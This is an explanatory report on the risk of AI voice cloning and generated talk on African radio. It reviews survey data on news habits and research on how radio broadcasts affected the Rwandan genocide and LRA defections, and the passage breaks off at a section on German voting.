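# AI-generated voice and radio persuasion where few people read the news

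## Who gets the news by ear, and how are radio's effects measured?

In many countries, a large share of adults read little and get most of their news as speech, through radio, phone calls, recorded messages and other people. Such a place is a low-literacy media environment. Until recently, nearly all of that speech came from people, but computer models can now produce it too. A synthetic voice is speech from such a model, and a voice clone is a synthetic voice made to sound like a particular real person.

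People can misuse these tools on air in two ways. They can clone a voice that listeners trust, such as a president's or a preacher's, and put out words that the person never spoke. Or a station owner, a party or a foreign government can fill airtime, or an automated phone line, with cheap generated talk that serves its purposes. The first method relies on trust that the speaker has already earned, while the second needs no famous voice and depends on how many people hear it and for how long.

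Ohamadike (2026), in *Africa’s dominant news source is underprepared for AI disinformation*, compares the risk of AI disinformation on radio to the Rwandan genocide of 1994, when the station RTLM urged its listeners to kill, and argues that many Africans still follow politics by radio. Whether the comparison is fair depends on who listens today and how much broadcasts influence them. Nearly all the evidence on that influence comes from stations with human presenters.

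### Who listens

The best figures come from Afrobarometer, a non-partisan survey network. In 2024 and 2025 its interviewers spoke face to face with 50,961 people in 38 African countries, in the language each respondent chose. Conroy-Krutz, Amewunou and Amakoh (2026), in *La manière dont les Africains s’informent évolue*, report that 59% get news from radio every day or a few times a week, against 53% for television, 50% for social media, 38% for other internet sources and 13% for newspapers. These averages count each country equally, Seychelles as much as Nigeria, so the 59% describes the average country rather than the African population as a whole.

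The table shows the share of each group that gets news from a given medium at least a few times a week. The poverty measure is based on how often a household went without food, water, medical care, cooking fuel or cash in the past year.

| Group | Radio | Television | Social media | Newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 59% | 53% | 50% | 13% |
| Men | 65% | 54% | 53% | 15% |
| Women | 53% | 51% | 46% | 10% |
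| No formal schooling | 53% | 29% | 22% | 4% |
| Primary schooling | 59% | 41% | 29% | 7% |
| Secondary schooling | 61% | 58% | 59% | 14% |
| Post-secondary | 61% | 76% | 84% | 25% |
| No poverty | 62% | 77% | 72% | 20% |
| Severe poverty | 55% | 39% | 37% | 10% |
| Urban | 59% | 69% | 65% | 16% |
| Rural | 60% | 35% | 34% | 8% |

Radio is often called the medium of the poor. The table shows that poor people and people without schooling listen slightly less than others do, but they have few other sources of news. An adult with a university education who hears something alarming on the radio can usually look for it on television or online. Among adults who never went to school, 53% follow radio news but only 22% follow news on social media, so fewer of them have a second source. About a third of this group (32%) do not get news from any of the five media even a few times a week, and any news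 that reaches them probably comes by word of mouth.

Women listen to radio less than men by 12 points, the widest gender gap for any medium. Conroy-Krutz and colleagues find this surprising because radio requires no reading or expensive equipment and is more likely than other media to use local languages.

In the 28 countries that Afrobarometer has surveyed regularly since 2014, the share of people who get news from radio at least a few times a week fell from 71% to 61% in a decade. Television's share barely changed. Social media's rose from 22% to 50%, though it gained only 3 points between the last two survey rounds. The share who often follow the news through at least one medium went from 84% to 85% over the same decade, which suggests that people switched channels and that few new people joined the audience. Adults under 36 now use social media for news slightly more than radio (58% against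 55%), while among those over 55 radio leads by 68% to 28%. In Madagascar 13% of people get news online at least a few times a week, compared with 88% in Mauritius.

Literacy figures show where else these conditions hold. According to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), 88% of the world's adults could read and write in 2024. In sub-Saharan Africa the figure was 69%, up from 64% in 2015. Both sub-Saharan Africa and Central and Southern Asia had 84 literate women for every 100 literate men. The Salesian Bulletin's *Literacy Day* (2026) reports that at least 739 million adults lack basic literacy, two-thirds of them women.

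The official test of literacy is whether someone can read and write a simple sentence about daily life (Our World in Data, 2026). Passing this easy test doesn't show that a person could follow a newspaper article or health instructions, so the number of adults who would struggle with written news must be larger than the number who count as illiterate.

National and regional literacy averages can hide places where fewer people can read. Literacy is above 95% in Latin America and the Caribbean as a whole, but Education Progress, a UNESCO data site, reports that it was 87% among rural women in Ecuador in 2024, only six percentage points higher than in 2001.

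### How speech travels

Ghana's regulator, the National Communications Authority, defines five classes of radio station in *Authorised Radio Stations* (2026). Public stations belong to the state broadcaster or to another body the government set up by law. Commercial stations are private and run for profit. Community stations are non-profit, and their owners and managers represent the community they serve. Campus stations operate within schools and universities. Foreign public stations relay broadcasters such as the BBC, Radio France Internationale and Voice of America under diplomatic arrangements.

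By the middle of 2026, Ghana's National Communications Authority had authorised 793 FM stations, of which 571 were on air, according to its *List of Authorised FM Broadcasting Stations in Good Standing* (2026). The authorised stations comprised 572 commercial, 162 community, 31 public, 24 campus and 4 foreign stations. Ghana has no separate class for religious stations, so a church or mosque that wants a frequency has to fit into one of these five. Greater Accra had 78 stations on air, and the North East region had 7. Kenya has more than 250 stations, according to Obonyo's *In Kenya, Radio Mirrors Life* (2026).

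Even without foreign relays, FM signals cross borders and shortwave can travel between continents, so a government may license every station on its soil and still not control what its citizens hear.

Call-in programmes are common across Africa, but few listeners call in. Only 6% of Afrobarometer respondents had contacted any media outlet in the past year, for instance by phoning a programme or writing to a newspaper. Liberia had the highest share, at 17%. Men were twice as likely as women to have done so, and the poorest were somewhat more likely than the well-off. A large audience therefore hears a few voices and may take them for public opinion. Producers often know callers only as voices on a phone line, which makes call-in programmes an obvious place to use a synthetic voice.

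Much radio listening happens in company, at home, in a market or on a bus, so ownership figures understate the audience. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) reports in *Propaganda and Conflict* that radio was the only source of news for most people in Rwanda before the genocide, yet the average ownership rate across the communes in his sample (the local unit above the village) was 34% in 1991. Many Rwandans must have listened to someone else's radio or heard the news secondhand.

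Phones let people send audio as well as receive it, including voice notes, which are short recorded messages sent through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. People who cannot read or write can record and play them, and anyone nearby can hear them. Stations broadcast voice notes from listeners, and people record radio clips and share them as voice notes, so a recording can move back and forth between private phones and public broadcasts.

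How much news travels this way is unclear. Afrobarometer's survey question names WhatsApp as an example of social media, so respondents who get news there can answer yes. *The signal is shifting* (Eghan, 2026) is therefore not quite right that Afrobarometer's data miss the WhatsApp groups of families, colleagues and former classmates, which it calls a parallel news system. But the question does not separate WhatsApp from Facebook, or voice notes from texts, and the 22% of unschooled adults who get news from social media may include many who listen to it.

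There is less evidence on automated phone lines than on any other channel. A person dials a number or receives a call and hears recorded speech, sometimes choosing topics by keypad. These lines work on the most basic phones and need no internet connection. A line that holds a conversation requires speech models that work over poor connections, and companies have started to build them. *AethexAI Raises $3 Million to Build Voice AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on a British start-up whose product is aimed at Africa's low-bandwidth phone networks. One small funding round is evidence of commercial interest, but not yet of wide use.

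### Hills as a natural experiment

Comparing a station's listeners with everyone else reveals little about the station's effect. People tend to choose stations they already agree with, and owners put transmitters where they expect a friendly audience. If a region with a party's station votes for that party, the station may have won the votes, or the party may have built it where it already had support.

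Researchers get round this with the terrain design. FM radio travels more or less in straight lines, so a ridge can block the signal to one village while a similar village a few kilometres away receives it clearly. If the ridge's position is unrelated to the villagers' politics, it determines who gets the signal roughly as randomly as a coin toss would in an experiment. Yanagizawa-Drott, who studied RTLM in this way, credits the economist Benjamin Olken with the first use of a similar method, in 2009.

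RTLM had two transmitters, a 1,000-watt one on Mount Muhe in the north-west and a 100-watt one in the capital, Kigali. He entered their positions, power and antenna heights, along with a digital terrain map, into software used by broadcast engineers, and it predicted the signal strength in every 90-by-90-metre square. He counted a square as having reception if an ordinary receiver could pick up the station there. He then laid village boundaries over the resulting map to calculate each village's radio coverage, the share of its area that the signal could reach.

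Raw coverage is far from random, because a signal weakens with distance and Mount Muhe stood in the political home region of the extremists behind the station. Yanagizawa-Drott held constant each village's distance from the transmitter, its average altitude and the unevenness of its ground, and compared villages only with others in the same commune. These controls remove most of the variation. Distance alone accounts for 44% of the differences in coverage, and commune for 72% (the two overlap). The remaining variation comes largely from whether a hilltop happens to stand between a village and the transmitter.

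He then estimated, for village i in commune c:

log(h) = β × r + (village controls) + (commune effect) + error

Here h is the number of people prosecuted for violence in the village, r is the village's radio coverage, and β, the quantity of interest, is the change in violence associated with coverage. He added one to every count because 20 of the 1,065 villages had no prosecutions and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

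The method works only if the leftover variation in coverage is as good as random. Yanagizawa-Drott tested this by checking whether coverage, after all the controls, was related to village traits that the broadcasts could not have changed, and he found no significant relationship. But he could not run the test on literacy, wealth or the ethnic make-up of households, the traits a sceptic would most want checked, because his census data on them identified the commune but not the village.

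The design itself has other weaknesses. Hills block roads and trade as well as radio waves, so controls for altitude matter a great deal, and no list of controls is certain to be complete. Errors in the predicted signal make it harder to tell which villages had reception, which tends to make a real effect look smaller. Broadcasts can also have spillover effects on people who never heard them but learned of them, or took their cue, from people who did. If listeners pass a message on to villages without reception, those villages are no longer a clean comparison, and a researcher who ignores this can put the station's total effect too low or too high.

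### Coverage is not listening

People in a village that receives a radio signal may not be listening. Some have no radio, some are out in the fields, and some prefer another station, which is common in places like Ghana's Ashanti region, where 95 stations are on air. No data exist on who listened to RTLM, so Yanagizawa-Drott's estimates measure how the signal's presence affected villages and don't directly measure how hearing the station affected a person.

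A radio signal's average effect across an area can be much smaller than its effect on the people who listen. If a quarter of people tune in and the signal raises some behaviour by 1 percentage point across the area, the average effect among listeners is 4 points if it affects only those listeners. Where a survey has asked people what they listen to, researchers can also use terrain to predict listening, then relate behaviour only to the part of listening that terrain explains.

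### The persuasion rate

Studies differ in how many people a message reached and how many of those already agreed with it, so their raw effects are hard to compare. Economists adjust for both with the persuasion rate, the percentage of people reached by a message, and not already acting as it urges, who change because of it. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced it in 2007 in a study of Fox News and American voters. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, give the formula:

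persuasion rate = 100 × (difference in behaviour ÷ difference in exposure) × 1 ÷ (1 − share already behaving that way)

An invented example shows how a persuasion rate is calculated. In towns with good reception of a party's radio station, 50% of adults hear it and 32% vote for the party. In towns without good reception, 10% hear it and 30% vote for the party. Dividing the 2-point difference in votes by the 40-point difference in listening gives 0.05, so going from no exposure to full exposure would add 5 points to the party's vote. If 30% would have voted for the party in any case, only the other 70% were open to persuasion, and the persuasion rate is 0.05 divided by 0.70, or about 7%.

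The starting share in this example is approximate because some people in the comparison towns also heard the station, so their 30% already includes a little persuasion. DellaVigna and Gentzkow correct for this by subtracting the comparison group's exposure times the full effect, here 0.10 × 0.05, which leaves 29.5%. The correction hardly changes the persuasion rate here, but it matters more when the comparison group has heard a lot of the message and the effect is large.

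A small change in behaviour can correspond to a high persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the hypothetical example of a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only a tenth of voters received it and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%. When researchers do not know how many people a message reached, they usually assume it reached everyone in the target group, which gives the lowest rate consistent with the data. In *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric and its effect on donations, the same estimate implies a rate of 0.94% if the rhetoric reached everybody and about 9.45% if it reached one person in ten. A terrain study that counts everyone within radio coverage as a listener produces a low figure for the same reason.

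The two kinds of misuse also affect different parts of the formula. A voice clone of a trusted speaker, if it works, raises the persuasion rate among those who hear it. Low-cost filler raises exposure, but only if people tune in. A hundred hours of generated talk on a station without an audience leaves the difference in exposure at zero. Persuasion rates from radio studies usually describe months of programming on a station that people had chosen to follow, and there is no simple way to convert them into a rate for a single forged clip.

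Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, point out that the standard rate is only one of two reasonable measures. This forward rate is the share of people moved by the message among those who would not have acted without it. The backward rate is the share who acted because of the message among those who heard it and acted. In the invented example, about 35% of those who hear the station vote for the party and 5 points of that are due to the station, so the backward rate is roughly 14%, twice the forward rate. The backward rate is probably more useful for apportioning blame after an election or a riot.

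Both calculations assume that the message pushes nobody the other way. If a broadcast wins over 7 listeners in 100 and repels 2, the data show a net gain of 5, and the formula understates how many people it persuaded. But in an earlier article, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, Jun and Lee found that the commonly used measure often overstates the true causal rate. The formula treats exposure as random and the persuasion rate as the same for everyone. Radio listeners pick their own station, and they seldom meet either condition.

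## Does radio cause violence, and can it reduce it?

People most often cite Rwanda's RTLM as proof that radio can cause killing, but researchers still disagree about how much of the killing it caused. The best evidence that radio can reduce violence comes from the same part of Africa, where stations urged fighters in a Ugandan rebel group to come home. Both cases involved human speakers broadcasting during a war.

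### RTLM in 1993 and 1994

In the early 1990s about a tenth of Rwandans were Tutsi, and most of the rest were Hutu. The Tutsi had once been the ruling elite, but after independence in 1962 Hutu politicians ran a one-party state. In October 1990 a rebel army of Tutsi refugees, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), invaded from Uganda. President Juvénal Habyarimana, a Hutu, signed a peace agreement with the rebels in August 1993.

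Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines, or RTLM, had gone on air the month before. Its founders belonged to Hutu Power, the extremist coalition whose militias later did most of the killing, and Yanagizawa-Drott names Habyarimana as one of its strongest backers. One founder, Ferdinand Nahimana, had run the government agency that regulated the media. He wrote editorials for the station and gave its journalists scripts to read. According to *Studying “Radio Machete”* (Richards, Baele and Coan, 2019), the founders wanted to counter the state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda, which then took a non-partisan line. Hutu hard-liners also gave away radio sets in the months before the genocide so that more people could listen.

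RTLM was livelier and less formal than Radio Rwanda and soon became the most popular station in the country. Mary Kimani, who analysed recordings of its broadcasts, found that the most common inflammatory statements were reports of RPF atrocities, claims that local Tutsi were part of the war or a conspiracy, and claims that the RPF wanted power over the Hutu. Presenters often called Tutsi *inyenzi*, or cockroaches.

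On 6 April 1994 attackers shot down the president's plane. The next morning Radio Rwanda played only classical music while RTLM reported the news. Within days extremists took over the government, and RTLM became its mouthpiece, with officials including the new prime minister, Jean Kambanda, speaking on air. The station called for the extermination of the Tutsi as an act of self-defence and made clear that the authorities would not punish Hutu who killed them. It also threatened Hutu who refused to take part by treating them as accomplices of the enemy, and militias and soldiers killed thousands of Hutu who opposed the new government. RTLM kept broadcasting until the RPF won the war in July. By then the killers had murdered at least 500,000 Tutsi.

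### Coverage and prosecutions

For the terrain design, Yanagizawa-Drott measured violence in each village using the records of the gacaca courts, local courts that Rwanda set up in 2001 to try people accused of taking part in the genocide. The courts' category for organisers, leaders and militia members had about 77,000 prosecutions, and he calls this militia violence. Their category for civilians who had killed or attacked people without belonging to an armed group had about 433,000, and he calls this individual violence.

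He found that going from no coverage to full coverage raised the number of people prosecuted in a village by 62 to 69%, depending on the controls he included. The effect on the whole country was much smaller, because RTLM's signal covered only 18.5% of the average village's area.

The average village had 4,850 inhabitants. If, hypothetically, 350 of them would have taken part without the station, a 65% increase would add about 230 people. That is about 5% of the 4,500 who would not otherwise have taken part, which is the persuasion rate if everyone in the village heard the station. The rate for Hutu adults would be higher, because the 4,500 include children and Tutsi.

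Militia violence stayed flat while the signal reached only a small part of a village, then rose sharply once coverage passed a critical level. The margins of error are wide, but this is the pattern one would expect if people joined a militia because they saw others joining.

Villages with good reception might differ from others simply because they had radio. As a placebo test, Yanagizawa-Drott repeated the analysis with Radio Rwanda, which was far less extreme, and found no significant effect on prosecutions. When he included both stations, RTLM's effect remained.

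Radio Rwanda was a flawed placebo. Richards and colleagues point out that its more moderate staff gradually left and that, when the genocide began, it and RTLM were airing similarly extreme content. The two stations also shared staff and equipment and regularly broadcast on the same frequencies. If RTLM's programmes went out over Radio Rwanda's eight transmitters, some of the villages that Yanagizawa-Drott counted as out of range could hear them, and his estimate of RTLM's effect is probably too low. If Radio Rwanda was itself inciting people to kill, distrust might explain its lack of effect, since Yanagizawa-Drott reports that listeners believed RTLM's news and were suspicious of Radio Rwanda's.

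The test is also imprecise for total violence, where the margin of error around Radio Rwanda's estimate of zero only just rules out an effect as large as RTLM's. The contrast between the stations is clearer for militia violence.

Prosecutions would understate RTLM's effect on violence, because where the station caused more deaths, fewer witnesses survived to accuse anyone. Yanagizawa-Drott therefore also used a household survey from 1999 and 2000, in which women in 332 villages reported how many of their children had died. More had died in villages with RTLM reception. The link held only for families who had lived in the village during the genocide, and it was mainly sons who had died, which fits with the killers targeting males more often. The survey could not separate murders from other deaths.

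Militia violence in a village also rose when more people in other villages within 10 kilometres could receive RTLM. An increase of 18 percentage points in the share of these neighbours with reception was associated with about 48% more militia prosecutions. The study found no such effect beyond 10 kilometres, and none on individual violence at any distance. Per person reached, a neighbour's reception had about a fifth of the effect of a villager's own, but the average village had some 96,600 people living within 10 kilometres.

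Errors in the coverage map could create a false spillover, because neighbours' reception helps predict a village's own. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that plausible errors would produce an apparent spillover of about 0.16 in his equation, compared with the 2.04 he found.

### How the 51,000 adds up

To estimate the station's total effect, Yanagizawa-Drott used his equations to calculate how many people the courts would have prosecuted if the station had reached no villages. He repeated this 500 times, varying the estimated effects within their margins of error, and averaged the results. He then scaled the results up to the whole country, because he could match records for only 1,065 of Rwanda's 1,513 villages.

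| | Prosecuted | Estimate without RTLM | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militia violence | 77,269 | 54,841 | 22,428 | 29.0% |
| – direct effect | | | 5,958 | 7.7% |
| – spillover | | | 16,470 | 21.3% |
| Individual violence | 432,557 | 404,240 | 28,317 | 6.5% |
| All violence | 509,826 | 459,111 | 50,715 | 9.9% |

The militia and individual figures add up to 50,745, which is 30 more than the total he reports. Militia members were 15% of those prosecuted but 44% of the people whose participation he attributes to RTLM. Nearly three-quarters of that militia effect is spillover.

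Based on the range of his 500 results, the true total could plausibly be from about 9,000 to 93,000 people, or 2% to 18% of all participants. The militia estimate is more certain, at roughly 10,000 to 35,000, while the range for individual violence just includes zero.

These are numbers of people prosecuted, and the number who took part may differ. An Association of American Universities article on the work of the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Nzitatira puts the number of civilians who joined killing groups at about 240,000, less than half the number of prosecutions. Nobody has village-level data on deaths. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, RTLM would have caused about 50,000 of them, but Yanagizawa-Drott calls that assumption speculative.

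### Schooling and other sources of news

Yanagizawa-Drott also asked whether education protected people from the broadcasts. He used the 1991 census to find the share of Hutu household heads in each commune who had at least some primary schooling, which averaged 58%. Where that share was six percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the effect of full RTLM coverage on violence was about half as strong. Results for literacy were similar.

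He calls this evidence suggestive, and there are good reasons for caution. Hills make radio reception close to random, but schools are not spread across communes in a similarly random way. Better-schooled communes may also have been richer, closer to towns or politically different. When he controlled for several traits, including wealth as measured by the share of Hutu homes with cement floors, the estimate hardly changed but became less certain. When he looked at militia and individual violence separately, some of the estimates were no longer statistically significant. He also had schooling data only by commune, so the result depends on differences between 128 communes rather than 1,065 villages.

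People with more schooling apparently did not find RTLM more convincing, even though Rwandan schools taught a history full of ethnic stereotypes that supported the Hutu governments. Schooling may have offset those lessons by making people more critical of what they heard or by letting them read other sources of news. Rwanda had at least 30 independent newspapers that did not side with the government parties, but few people in the countryside could read them. Yanagizawa-Drott thinks the newspapers explain at least part of education's effect.

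His data cannot separate the two explanations, because the same people had both the schooling and the newspapers. The difference matters for present-day Africa, where many radio listeners without schooling have no second source of news. A second trusted station could help people who can't read if the protection came from other sources of news, but it would help less if the protection came from critical habits.

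### What the perpetrators said

The political scientist Scott Straus doubts that RTLM drove the genocide. In a 2007 article, which he later condensed in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he compared several kinds of imperfect evidence and concluded that the station's effects were real but "marginal and conditional".

He begins with the station's range. The genocide happened across the country, but at the trial of RTLM's founders a Rwandan radio technician testified that the station had a 100-watt transmitter in Kigali and a weaker one on Mount Muhe. If the technician was right, the signal missed large areas where people killed Tutsi. Yanagizawa-Drott's coverage map depends on conflicting figures from the government's broadcasting office, which put the Muhe transmitter at ten times the power of the one in Kigali.

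The killing started at once in some regions and took two weeks or more to start in others, and in one commune under government control, Giti, there was no genocide. Straus then compared the starting dates for about two-thirds of Rwanda's communes with four guesses about RTLM's reach, since he had no reliable coverage map. None fitted well. The killing began early in most of the area the technician described, but it also began early in many places outside that area. Another guess was that flat, low-lying regions had the best reception, yet the killing started sooner in the mountains. This test is weak, because a hill blocks the signal to villages behind it but improves reception for people on top.

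Straus also argues that the worst broadcasts came too late to explain most of the killing, which took place between 6 April and early May. The most violent language in the surviving transcripts dates from mid-May onwards, when the government was losing the war. Straus counted five kinds of inflammatory language, such as calls to "fight" or "kill", in 34 translated transcripts. But only four of those date from the weeks when most of the killing took place, and 11 are undated. Richards and colleagues later found 251 RTLM transcripts in Kinyarwanda, the national language, in three online archives, and could find no translation for 147 of them. They also warn that counting words in translation is unreliable, because killers used coded language such as *gukora* ("to work"), which sometimes meant "to kill". Straus accepts that more extreme broadcasts from April may have been lost.

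His strongest evidence comes from interviews he conducted in 2002 with 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. Asked whether the radio had led them to take part, 85% of those who answered said no. None named radio as the main reason they took part or as the main cause of the genocide. Most said someone had recruited them in person, usually an official, a local leader or a group of violent men. The recruiters went from house to house or approached people in markets, in bars and at public meetings.

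The 85% is hard to dismiss. Straus acknowledges that prisoners may lie, but a man looking for an excuse would have had good reason to blame the radio. A better objection is that people often don't know what influenced them indirectly. A farmer who joined because a militia leader came to his door would truthfully say that radio had not led him to join, even if RTLM had persuaded the militia leader.

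The survey partly supports that objection. The 15% who said radio had incited them were more likely than the others to have led the killing and committed more violence. Straus cannot say whether radio caused this, because men who already hated Tutsi may have chosen to listen to RTLM. But he accepts that the station probably hardened the views of a minority and encouraged some local leaders, and that it let people know who held power and what the authorities wanted.

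Yanagizawa-Drott uses these same interviews to explain his spillover result. He argues that radio persuaded or emboldened a few men, who then recruited others face to face, sometimes in villages that had no signal. Even on his figures, about 90% of participants would have taken part without RTLM, so he and Straus disagree less about its importance than the titles of their articles suggest. *Rhetoric and violence in the Rwandan genocide II*, a Good Authority comment on an early draft of his study, also points out that an average effect measured during a genocide cannot disprove Straus's claim that such broadcasts matter only where violence is already under way. Every village in the study was in a country at war, so the study cannot show what the same broadcasts would have done in peacetime.

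### Is coverage a good stand-in for listening?

In 2018 Gordon Danning published another critique, which he summarised for FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*. He accepts that some RTLM broadcasts helped people who were already killing, by telling them where to find victims and reading out the licence plates of cars in which people were fleeing. But he doubts that the station turned ordinary listeners into killers.

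Danning's first objection is that the share of a village's area with a signal is a poor measure of how many people listened. Rwandans often gathered to listen where reception was good, so a signal covering 20% of a village might reach far more than 20% of its people. Many also farmed on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. He mentions a militia member who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard.

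All this is plausible, but it is a good reason to doubt the exact percentages and a weaker reason to think RTLM had no effect. If people in villages with a poor signal heard the station anyway, the measured effect would usually be too small, as it would be with errors in the predicted signal. It could be too large only if the errors were correlated with the violence, for example if people gathered round a radio more often in villages with strong militias.

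His second objection uses a prediction test. He built one statistical model to predict how many people in each area took part in the violence, using the original study's variables, and a second that left out radio reception. The two predicted almost equally well, so he concludes that reception is unlikely to have caused violence.

That conclusion does not follow, because a cause can have a large effect where it is present and still add little to a prediction. If a contaminated well doubles the death rate in one village out of a hundred, knowing about the well hardly improves a forecast of deaths across all hundred villages, since age and poverty explain far more. Something can also predict an outcome well without causing it, as umbrellas predict rain.

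A rough calculation for Rwanda gives the same answer. RTLM's coverage typically differed by about 12 percentage points between villages in the same commune. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that full coverage raises log prosecutions by 0.5, so a 12-point difference would raise them by 0.06. Judging from the averages he reports, log prosecutions typically differ between villages by about 0.75, so coverage would explain less than 1% of the variation in violence. Danning's test would therefore have found almost no difference between the models even if Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate were correct.

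The test is still useful as a warning against reading too much into statistical significance. A result can pass the usual threshold by chance, but it is less likely to be a fluke if it also improves predictions for new data. The warning applies most to Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate for individual violence, because it is significant only at the looser 10% level.

### Starting the violence or spreading it

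Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton (2024), in *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict*, separate when the killing began in an area from how many people took part, two questions that the earlier dispute had mixed together. Using new coverage data, they found that the violence was more likely to start immediately in areas that RTLM reached, but they found no significant link between coverage and the level of participation. They describe their measures of coverage and participation as more accurate than those in earlier studies.

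They suggest that the broadcasts helped create a critical mass, a group large enough to start the killing in a particular place. After that, other forces determined how many joined. This fits Straus's account of small groups of leaders and violent young men who then recruited their neighbours. It also somewhat resembles Yanagizawa-Drott's finding that militia violence jumped once coverage passed a certain level.

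Their result on participation contradicts his estimate of 51,000, and it is the better measured of the two if their description of the data is correct. Still, "no significant association" can mean that an effect is too small to detect, and the low end of his range is only 2% of participants. The finding on timing is also uncertain, because RTLM's mountain transmitter stood in the north-west, where the extremists had their political base and the killing began early. Local politics might therefore explain both the coverage and the early start. The authors report that their findings held up under many versions of the analysis.

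The evidence as a whole suggests that RTLM probably made the killing start sooner in some places and drew in militia members, who then recruited others. Its direct effect on ordinary civilians is uncertain and may have been small. An earlier start matters a great deal in a genocide that killed most of its victims within about a month, because victims have less time to flee and moderate officials have less time to organise.

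### Broadcasts that asked fighters to come home

The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA) is a rebel group that Joseph Kony formed in northern Uganda in 1988. It relied heavily on abducting children and forcing them to fight. In 2000 Uganda offered an amnesty to members who surrendered, but many fighters were afraid to return, because the group punished disloyalty with death and had forced many of them to kill relatives or neighbours. Stations in the Ugandan towns of Lira and Gulu began broadcasting "come home" programmes. Parents said on air that their children would be welcome and forgiven, and former fighters said they were alive, free and well. Other messages explained where and how to surrender safely.

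After a military offensive in 2008 scattered the Lord's Resistance Army across remote parts of the Democratic Republic of Congo, South Sudan and the Central African Republic, the United Nations and the American charity Invisible Children paid to build or enlarge local radio stations there. One of them, Radio Zereda, had been running on a car battery, with an umbrella frame as its antenna. In 2011 its range grew to almost 200 kilometres.

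Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2020), in *The Reach of Radio*, measured what these broadcasts achieved between 2008 and 2015. They surveyed the stations about their equipment and schedules and divided the region into squares of about 14 by 14 kilometres. For each square and year they calculated how much messaging the area received:

intensity = sum over all stations of (share of the square that the station covers × hours of defection messages it broadcasts per day)

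If one station covers half of a square and broadcasts two hours of messages a day, and another covers all of it and broadcasts half an hour a day, the square has an intensity of 1.5 hours.

Like Yanagizawa-Drott, they used hills for random variation in the signal. He had only a single fixed map of RTLM's coverage, but these stations opened and expanded over eight years, so the researchers could also compare each square with itself in other years. This removes the influence of the place's permanent features, such as its terrain or distance from a border. They combined this with a database of LRA attacks, abductions, deaths and returns.

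The broadcasts increased defections and reduced violence. The American Economic Association's *Rebel radio* (2020) attributes to them about 1,151 fewer deaths and 297 of the 2,073 returns in the data, or one in seven. An extra 20 minutes of messages a day reduced the number of attacks on civilians and clashes with security forces by 1%.

These totals depend a good deal on the method. The working paper, Armand, Atwell and Gomes (2017), also titled *The Reach of Radio*, had put the number of deaths prevented at between 2,222 and 2,586 and the additional returns at 520, roughly twice the published figures. The working paper gives more detail on how the broadcasts worked, and those details are probably more reliable than its totals:

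- A small amount of messaging did almost nothing. More than an hour a day across a whole square cut deaths by about 15% and raised the number of returns by 6%.
- Fighters mostly left alone or in pairs. The researchers found no sign that one departure set off others and no strong evidence of spillover to neighbouring squares.
- Looting rose, by nearly 10% in the areas with the most messaging. Food accounted for the largest increase, which suggests that weakened groups were stealing to survive.
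- The broadcasts did not measurably change the number of abductions.

Spillover probably differed from Rwanda because attacking a village is easier and safer in a large group, so each recruit makes joining more attractive to others. Leaving an armed group unnoticed is easier for one person than for ten.

When the world price of cotton rose, there was also less violence and the messages worked better. When the price of groundnuts (peanuts) rose, there was more violence and they worked less well. Economists generally explain opposite effects like these by noting that a higher price for a crop that small farmers grow with a lot of labour raises what a fighter could earn at home, while a higher price for goods that are easy to seize makes armed robbery more profitable. The researchers could not establish exactly why cotton and groundnuts differed, and it isn't clear whether this explanation applies.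 But the result suggests that persuasion works better on people who have a livelihood to return to.

The working paper also reports that 65.5% of the former fighters interviewed in Congo had heard the broadcasts themselves, and 95.5% had heard them or heard other members talk about them. Two-thirds said the messages influenced their decision to return. In a survey by Invisible Children, 89% of returnees called the messages influential, but that charity was funding the programme, and people who had just accepted an amnesty had reason to speak well of it.

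Figures from South Sudan support Danning's point that signal coverage is a poor measure of how many people listen. In two counties affected by the LRA, 65% of households had heard the messages in 2013, though only 33% owned a radio and only 27% could receive the signal at home. Many had listened in communal places. A separate study by Rigterink and Schomerus, cited in the working paper, found that messages meant for LRA fighters made some civilians there more anxious and more afraid of an attack.

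### What the cases have in common

In these cases, radio changed violence where there were already armed groups for it to influence. RTLM's clearest effect was on militias, and the LRA broadcasts addressed men and children who were already fighting. *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020), a study of BBC broadcasts to Italy during the Nazi occupation, supports this pattern. Sunspots affect how well radio signals travel over long distances, so reception varied from month to month for reasons unrelated to Italian politics. The broadcasts strongly increased resistance violence by helping resistance groups coordinate, but had no lasting effect on how motivated the population was to oppose the regime.

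All three sets of broadcasts also had a government or an army behind them. RTLM could promise killers that nobody would punish them, because its backers controlled the state. The messages to the LRA relied on an amnesty law, and Ross (2016), in *Encouraging Rebel Demobilization by Radio in Uganda and the D.R. Congo*, notes that the stations worked with military forces. The BBC was the broadcaster of a country at war with the occupiers. In each case listeners had reason to think someone could follow through on what they heard.

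These conditions are a pattern in a few wars, and no study has tested whether they are necessary. Researchers chose these broadcasts because they took place in well-known conflicts, and they have not measured similar appeals in places without armed groups or official support.

Trust is harder to measure than coverage, and most of the evidence on it comes from interviews. Kenneth Banya, Kony's former chief military adviser, told The Independent after his capture that he believed the former commanders he heard on the radio because "these men are not liars". By then Kony had forbidden all but his most senior commanders to listen, and Banya secretly passed the messages on to younger fighters. Researchers writing for Good Authority found that defection messages worked best when they targeted particular commanders, for example with recordings from their relatives. Some of the fighters who said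 the messages had helped them decide to leave still said they preferred to surrender to American troops, because they were afraid of the Ugandan authorities.

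## Does radio change how people vote?

Researchers can measure radio's effect on voting more precisely than its effect on violence, because every district has official vote counts from before and after a station changes hands. In Germany, the United States and Croatia, broadcasts typically moved a party's vote share by a few percentage points, sometimes in the opposite direction from what the broadcaster wanted.

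### Germany before and after January 1933

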